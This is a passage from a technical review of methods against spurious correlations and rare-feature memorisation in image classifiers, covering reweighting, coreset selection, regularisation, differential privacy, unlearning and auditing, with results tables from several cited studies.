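MARLA trains a network on 80% of the training set and uses the rest to correct it. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and γ is a constant. With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with *p* = 0.95. The ratio between any two weights can't exceed e^γ, or about 55, so a few extreme mistakes can't dominate.

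The method then finds the *k* directions in which the weighted examples vary most in the last hidden layer. It leaves the network unchanged and adds a correction to its outputs:

new outputs = old outputs + *A*ᵀ*V*ᵀ*z*

Here *z* is the example's position in the layer, the columns of *V* are the *k* directions, and MARLA trains only the weights in *A*. With two classes and five directions, *A* has 10 weights.

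When Gourabathina and colleagues removed the limit and trained the entire last layer, worst-group accuracy without group labels fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. The limit therefore helps, at least on these datasets, but it also means MARLA can't repair a network whose hidden layers don't capture the core feature.

### Training on a chosen subset

A developer can also discard most of the majority examples instead of giving exceptions more weight. A small subset chosen to represent the full training set is called a *coreset*. Researchers developed coresets to reduce the computation needed for training. Coreset methods usually score each example's difficulty and keep the hardest or easiest ones.

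*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five scores for selecting training examples on ten datasets. One of them, EL2N, measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. Hard examples by this measure include many exceptions, so selecting the hardest examples weakened the spurious correlation, but it did not reliably help the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on 40% of the data.

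| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |

Choosing the hardest examples worked better than choosing random ones on six of the ten datasets, equally well on one and worse on three, all of which appear in this table. On Waterbirds, choosing hard examples helped only when the subset was larger than about 10% of the data.

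To find out why a less biased subset could still give poor results, Dharmasiri and colleagues used the true group labels to make subsets with identical group sizes. Networks trained on the hardest examples from each group did no better than networks trained on random examples from each group, and often did worse. Balancing the groups is therefore not enough, because the examples also have to be good enough to teach the core feature.

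*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* computes two difficulty scores for each example, because a single score can't show whether an image is hard because of its background or because of the bird. The first score is the example's loss in the biased network, averaged over training. The second is its average loss in the main network, which trains with the biased network's log-probabilities added. Earlier work had shown that the loss accumulated over training gives a bound on the memorisation score, so these averages can substitute for retraining without each example and take much less computation.

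To select a training subset, the method first clusters the examples by their losses in the biased network and keeps those with high losses, which are likely exceptions. It then fills the rest of the subset with likely majority examples, choosing those with the easiest core features if the subset is large, or a mixture of difficulties if it is small, to keep it varied. An ordinary network then trains on this subset with balanced classes.

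| Dataset | All data | Random 10% with balanced groups | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

MetaShift and UrbanCars are image datasets with misleading backgrounds. The selection used no group labels, yet it matched or beat random balanced subsets on three datasets and came within a point of them on Waterbirds. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%, a larger drop than with most methods in the previous section.

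Removing a few majority examples may be enough if they are the right ones. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) showed that removing a small share of the examples with the spurious feature greatly improved worst-group accuracy, particularly when the core features in those examples were hard to learn. This makes sense because a network can learn about lakes from an image of a blurred duck on a clear lake, but not much about ducks. Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to find these examples, however, so their result supports removing them but doesn't show how to find them without labels.

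### Mislabelled examples

Mislabelled pictures are hard to distinguish from exceptions with any of these methods. If a landbird in a forest is labelled "waterbird", a biased network's prediction and a held-out prediction will both disagree with the label, and the loss will be high.

Even a few wrong labels can matter. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land were mislabelled as waterbirds, the training set would contain 35 of these errors alongside only 56 real waterbirds on land. More than a third of the apparent waterbirds on land would then be errors, and giving them more weight would teach the network that some landbirds are waterbirds. MAT would require the network to favour each wrong label by a large extra margin.

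Mislabelled examples may explain some of the coreset results. Dharmasiri and colleagues point out that such examples are known to have high difficulty scores. When they left out the hardest 3%, worst-group accuracy improved in several cases where small subsets of hard examples had done very badly. CelebA, where the hardest examples gave the worst result, is also known for inconsistent labels, as Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

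The two scores from the de-biasing method could help tell exceptions from mislabelled examples. A waterbird on land should have a high loss in the biased network but a lower one in the main network, once the main network has learned about birds. A mislabelled landbird should have a high loss in both. The published method doesn't use this difference, because it picks at random among the examples with a high loss in the biased network. Discarding examples with high losses in both networks could also remove the only picture of a rare duck species, which is worth keeping.

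### Hidden use of group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still use them for tuning. With JTT, researchers must decide when to stop training the first network and how much weight to give the examples it misclassifies. They usually choose both settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The critical-neuron fine-tuning described earlier also relied on such labels.

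Gourabathina and colleagues compared this practice with tuning by the accuracy on the worst *class*, which needs no group labels.

| Method | Tuned with | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Classes | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| JTT | Groups | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| JTT | Classes | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% |
| MARLA | Groups | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
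| MARLA | Classes | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 69.7% |

Without validation groups, JTT beats ERM by only 2 points on Waterbirds and does worse than ERM on the other three datasets. The JTT results with groups come from earlier work, so differences in the code may account for part of the gap. On GRACE, a set of heart patient records with groups based on age and sex, the researchers tuned the methods both with and without groups themselves. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 90.2% with groups and 67.2% without, and AFR's was 87.6% and 52.7%. ERM reached 93.3% without any group labels, so neither method improved on it there.

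Published comparisons don't always make clear which methods use group labels for validation. Li and colleagues list JTT and AFR as using no validation labels and give their Waterbirds results as 86.7% and 90.4%. But Bayat and colleagues and Gourabathina and colleagues both list those same results as relying on validation group labels. Li and colleagues' comparison therefore overstates how well these older methods work without labels.

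MARLA depends much less on validation groups, losing at most 2.2 points without them. XRM can infer groups for the validation set as well, which avoids the need for labels there. But the drop in MAT's accuracy on CivilComments shows that inferred groups can't always replace real ones.

Developers may also know about some groups but not others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that leaving a group out of group DRO can be harmful. Any dataset has at least one group whose omission means that either the ERM solution is already among the best for the remaining groups, or group DRO can select a solution that does worse than ERM on the omitted group. In their CivilComments experiments, which used a single known identity for tuning and training, group DRO still improved on ERM. Its accuracy on the worst of all the groups was 62.9% to 66.7%, depending on the identity, compared with 48.0% for ERM.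 MARLA reached 65.2% to 66.8%, but AFR fell to about 38%.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

The standard datasets have dozens or hundreds of exceptions in each minority group. Delzer and Bender tested remedies on much smaller image datasets, most with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In these, each minority group had 8 training and 2 validation pictures. The tasks included recognising smiles, finding cancer in tissue samples and judging the maturity of ovarian follicles. The follicle dataset was larger, and its correlation occurred naturally.

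The study tests what happens when inferred groups replace true ones, though it doesn't include JTT, LfF or MAT. To infer the groups, Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap for every picture showing which parts most affected the network's answer, and then clusters the heatmaps. A cluster of heatmaps that highlight a watermark, for example, suggests that the network uses the watermark.

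They compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with three methods that build on explanations of a network's decisions:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in a hidden layer that represents the spurious feature and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the network for responding to it.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** makes small edits to pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher judges whether the true class has changed, and if it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.

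SpRAy produced usable groups for only five of the nine dataset versions, and the table averages the results over those five. Each result is the mean accuracy over the four groups, with every group counted equally.

| Method | True groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
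| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (needs no groups) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Every method that uses groups had a lower average with inferred groups, but all of them still improved on the uncorrected networks. These averages leave out the four dataset versions where SpRAy, the method for inferring groups, failed. They include both versions of a hair-colour task in which the spurious feature was the person's sex. SpRAy therefore failed where the spurious feature was most complex and where a developer would be least likely to notice it by eye.

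CFKD came out ahead, but it had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. On one version of the cancer dataset, CFKD also lowered worst-group accuracy, from 42.1% to 36.2%. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures instead of held-out ones, and it had only 32 of them on most datasets.

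With so few exceptions, tuning becomes unreliable, and even a perfectly labelled validation set may not be enough to choose between remedies. Accuracy on a validation group of two pictures can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one network would get 80% of new pictures from that group right and another would get 60%. On two pictures, the worse network would score higher 15% of the time and tie 39% of the time. Some methods even did better with inferred groups than with true ones, and Delzer and Bender attribute such results mostly to the tiny validation groups.

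## Ways to stop a rare feature from being memorised

Balancing and reweighting need training examples that break the spurious correlation. Suppose that only one chest X-ray in a training set of 10,000 has "JOHN" in the corner, and it shows pneumonia. Sorting the X-rays by name and diagnosis gives four groups, but the group of healthy patients with the name is empty. Group DRO can't give weight to an empty group, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no data. Balancing only the other three groups would make memorisation more likely, because the X-ray with the name would have a third of the total weight.

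Methods that use a network's mistakes to find exceptions have the same problem, since the X-ray with the name isn't an exception. The network gets the X-ray right if it is easy to diagnose, so these methods don't flag it. If it is hard to diagnose, Just Train Twice might flag it and count it 50 times, which would strengthen the link between the name and pneumonia.

A developer who knew about the name could delete it, or paste it onto X-rays with other diagnoses so that it no longer predicted anything. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a rare spurious feature can be hard to identify. A remedy for unknown features has to weaken the influence of all rare features.

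### Weight decay, input noise and gradient clipping

Yang and colleagues tested three general methods at a range of strengths: weight decay, input noise (random values added to the pixels of training images) and gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. They averaged the results over training sets that had between 1 and 100 images with the added pattern.

At suitable strengths, weight decay and input noise lowered the spurious score, the share of test images on which the pattern clearly raises the probability of its class. They also improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Gradient clipping helped only when it was strong enough to reduce ordinary accuracy. None of the three methods removed the correlation completely.

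Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, and only the few images with a rare pattern counteract this pull on the pattern's weights. In the linear model described earlier, with a nearly noiseless pattern in 0.1% of the positive examples, a penalty of 0.1 reduces the pattern's effect from 0.17 to 0.003 and the core feature's only from 0.50 to 0.48. Clipping the average gradient of a whole batch can shorten it but doesn't change its direction, so an image with the pattern still contributes the same share of the step.

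### Regularisation with a single marked image

Hartley and colleagues were more pessimistic. They put a small letter A in one training image and tried weight decay, dropout, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images) and batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside a network). For each method, they reported the highest M score (the average rise in probability) from ten training runs. These scores ranged from 0.008 to 0.020 on MNIST and from 0.011 to 0.190 on Fashion-MNIST.

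They concluded that regularisation does not significantly reduce memorisation, but their comparison included no networks trained without it. In their main experiment, the same kind of convolutional network had an average M of 0.4 on Fashion-MNIST, about twice the highest score with any of the four methods, so the methods may have helped. The evidence is weak either way, because only two of the ten networks in the main experiment memorised the letter.

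Hartley and Tsaftaris included unregularised networks in their 2022 study. Their score measures how much more the letter changes a network's output than a random patch does.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.0013 | 0.0093 | 0.018 |
| Dropout | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.38 |
| Data augmentation | 0.0033 | 0.0065 | 0.13 |
| Dropout and augmentation | 0.0013 | 0.029 | 0.44 |
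| Batch normalisation | 0.039 | 0.00097 | 1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised the average score from 0.018 to 0.13. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that this happens because the network sees a slightly different version of the marked image in every epoch, which has the same effect as adding more marked images. Their explanation is plausible, but the KL-based score can also rise without a larger change in probability, and its averages leave out images with negative scores. On Fashion-MNIST, the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

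### Why the studies disagree

| | Yang and colleagues | Hartley and colleagues | Hartley and Tsaftaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Small mark, or noise over the whole image | Letter A, 5 × 5 pixels | Letter A, 5 × 5 pixels |
| Training images with it | 1 to 100, results averaged | 1 | 1 |
| Measure | Share of test images where the probability rises by more than 0.1 | Average rise in probability, highest of ten runs | KL divergence compared with a random patch, averaged over positive scores |

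The number of images with the pattern could explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues' average would improve even if weight decay helped only when 20 or 100 images had the pattern, so their result doesn't show that weight decay protects against a feature in a single image. The size of the feature probably matters less, since they found similar trends for the small mark and the noise.

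The threshold in the spurious score can also exaggerate the effect of a remedy. If weight decay reduces the rise in probability from 0.12 to 0.08 on every test image, the spurious score falls from 1 to 0, as if the problem had been eliminated, while M falls only from 0.12 to 0.08.

Weight decay and input noise seem worth using because they add little computation, but choosing their strength is difficult. Yang and colleagues could see which settings worked because they had added the pattern themselves. A developer could also plant an artificial mark and choose the settings that best stop the model from memorising it, but none of these studies tests whether the best setting for one mark also works for others.

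### Large learning rates

Another option that needs little extra compute is to train with a higher learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network at many learning rates, up to the point where training broke down. Most of the networks trained at a constant rate, without weight decay, until they classified every training example correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest reported test accuracy across the learning rates. The CelebA figures are for the worst group, and the other test sets do not contain the spurious correlation.

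| Dataset | Network | Exceptions in training | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 2.5% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Bright digit beside a dim one | ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Digit combined with a photograph | ResNet-18 | 10% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 0.9% (blond men) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

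Higher learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, and well-tuned weight decay did almost as well. In a separate comparison on coloured digits, the best accuracy was 92.2% from changing the learning rate, 89.7% from weight decay and 94.3% from both.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of high learning rates to the size of the network's outputs, which grow quickly at those rates. Suppose a network relies on colour, with a margin of 1 on the majority examples and −1 on the exceptions. The logistic loss is 0.31 on each majority example and 1.31 on each exception. If exceptions make up 2.5% of the data, they account for about 10% of the total loss. Making the outputs five times as large raises that share to 95%. Training then concentrates on the exceptions, much as it does with reweighting.

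The paper also claims that large learning rates help with "hidden/rare" spurious correlations in ordinary datasets. It reports that networks trained at higher rates were more accurate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and that maps of the most influential pixels showed less reliance on backgrounds in the two CIFAR datasets. These results support the claim about hidden correlations but leave the claim about rare ones untested, because backgrounds are common features and the experiments included no planted rare feature. The proposed mechanism also depends on examples that break the correlation, and a name that appears on only one X-ray has no such examples. A larger learning rate might even strengthen the link between the name and the diagnosis.

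### The guarantee of differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model, whatever features the example has. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

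Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance, usually far below 1 divided by the number of examples. Let *S* be the set of models that diagnose pneumonia more often when "JOHN" is in the corner. If 1% of training runs without the name produce a model in *S* by chance, then with ε = 1 at most about 2.7% of runs with the name can do so. With ε = 8, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee doesn't restrict the share of such runs in this case.

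The usual method is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD). Each step has four parts:

1. Form a batch by including each training example with a small, fixed probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise in proportion to *C*.
4. Update the weights with the result.

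Clipping each example's gradient separately limits how far that example can move the weights, and the noise hides the movement that remains. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way from the start. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 text sequences per batch, so each of the roughly 13 billion sequences appeared about four times. Those four appearances could move the weights by at most 4*C* in total, where *C* is the clipping limit. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.61*C* per step, which adds up to about 194*C* over all of training.

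A network can still easily learn a common feature despite the noise that differential privacy adds. If 1% of the sequences share a feature, about 5,000 gradients in every batch can push the weights in the same direction. Differential privacy can therefore stop a network from memorising one patient's name without stopping it from using the background in Waterbirds.

### Several examples with the same feature

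The guarantee weakens quickly when several examples have the same feature. Removing *k* examples means applying the definition *k* times, so e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε), and δ grows as well. With ε = 1, the limit on the change in probability is a factor of 2.7 for one example, 20 for three and about 22,000 for ten. The guarantee would therefore barely limit the effect of a scanner mark on ten X-rays, although the true effect could be much smaller than the limit.

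Repeated text causes the same problem in language models. VaultGemma's guarantee has ε = 2 for a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and it applies separately to each copy of a repeated sequence. The training data could include the same document up to seven times. For text that appears in three sequences, ε is effectively 6, which raises the limit from a factor of 7 to about 400.

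Removing duplicates would therefore make the guarantee more meaningful, and it should also reduce memorisation in ordinary training. It may not be enough alone, since even a single copy of a secret had a clear effect on the translation model that Carlini and colleagues tested. Software that detects only identical documents would also miss a name that appears in several different ones.

Google tested VaultGemma for memorised text by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma, but all the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some. The test only detects copied passages, so it wouldn't detect a link between a rare word and a particular answer.

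### The cost in accuracy

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 56.4% for DP-SGD at ε = 1 without pretraining, a result from 2022. The ordinary ResNet-20s in Yang and colleagues' experiments reached about 89%. The 2026 paper's method reaches 82.96% at ε = 1, but it protects only the training images and not their labels. That weaker guarantee may be enough for a name in the corner of an image, because adding the name does not change the label.

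Language models also lose accuracy. The table compares VaultGemma with two ordinary models, Gemma 3 1B and the much older GPT-2 1.5B.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. The large drop on TriviaQA is still unsurprising, since many facts appear in only a few documents. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any rare example, whether it is useful, like the antique sled, or private, like a patient's name.

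DP-SGD is also slow. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), an epoch takes 10 to 30 times as long as with ordinary SGD, because DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately.

Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by pretraining a model on public data in the ordinary way and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, but this doesn't protect the pretraining data. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller for medical images, which look very different from most public photographs. They recommend testing private training on chest X-rays and retinal scans as well as on the usual datasets.

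### Deleting examples after training

If someone discovers the X-ray with the name after training, retraining from scratch without it would remove its influence but could take a lot of computation. *Machine unlearning* is meant to achieve the same result with less computation. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between exact methods, designed to remove an example's influence completely, and approximate methods, designed only to reduce it.

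Yang and colleagues tried two approximate methods on networks that had learned their strongest noise pattern from between 3 and 100 images. The first, incremental retraining, continued training for another 70 epochs without those images. The second used *influence functions* to estimate how the weights would have differed without them:

new weights ≈ old weights + (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(*x*ᵢ)

The sum is over the deleted images, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on each image, and *H* is the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss near the current weights. Both methods left the spurious score about as high as before on all three datasets.

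A likely reason is that the networks already fitted their training data well. The remaining images therefore have small gradients, so further training on them changes little, and none of them shows the pattern with a different label. The deleted images have small gradients too, which makes the estimated correction small. The influence formula is also only a first-order approximation, and earlier research found it unreliable for deep networks.

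Many newer methods still estimate the correction from the Hessian, including the one in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*. Yang and colleagues recommend testing any deletion method directly by planting a rare pattern, deleting the images that contain it, and checking whether the spurious score falls. Some methods guarantee a result close to full retraining, but they mostly apply to simpler models than neural networks.

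### Cleaning images before training and use

Removing the feature before training avoids these problems. Hartley and colleagues recommend software that finds and removes personal information printed on training images. They also suggest a filter that rejects or alters such images once the model is in use, but they tested neither proposal.

Filtering names out of the images a network is given after training would help even if the filter on its training images had missed one, because a memorised name can't affect a diagnosis if it never appears in the network's input again. When text always appears in the same place, covering that area in every image may be safer than relying on software to find each name, because a single missed name may be especially easy to memorise.

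Cleaning also works only for the kinds of feature someone thought to remove. When Hartley and colleagues removed the name from test X-rays, a heatmap showed the network relying on another spurious feature instead.

### Auditing a finished model

An auditor who suspects that a network has memorised a particular name can calculate the black-box M score without the training data. However, as explained earlier, a positive score alone doesn't show memorisation.

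The test would be more convincing if the auditor compared the effect of "JOHN" with that of 99 similar names, each added to the same images in the same typeface and position. If the network had memorised none of the names, "JOHN" would have the largest effect in only about one in 100 audits. The exposure measure for language models similarly compares the real secret with alternatives.

The auditor also has to reproduce the feature accurately. On CIFAR-10, Hartley and colleagues found that removing a single pixel from the letter A changed the M score significantly. An audit with the wrong typeface or a slightly different position could therefore miss a name that the network had memorised.
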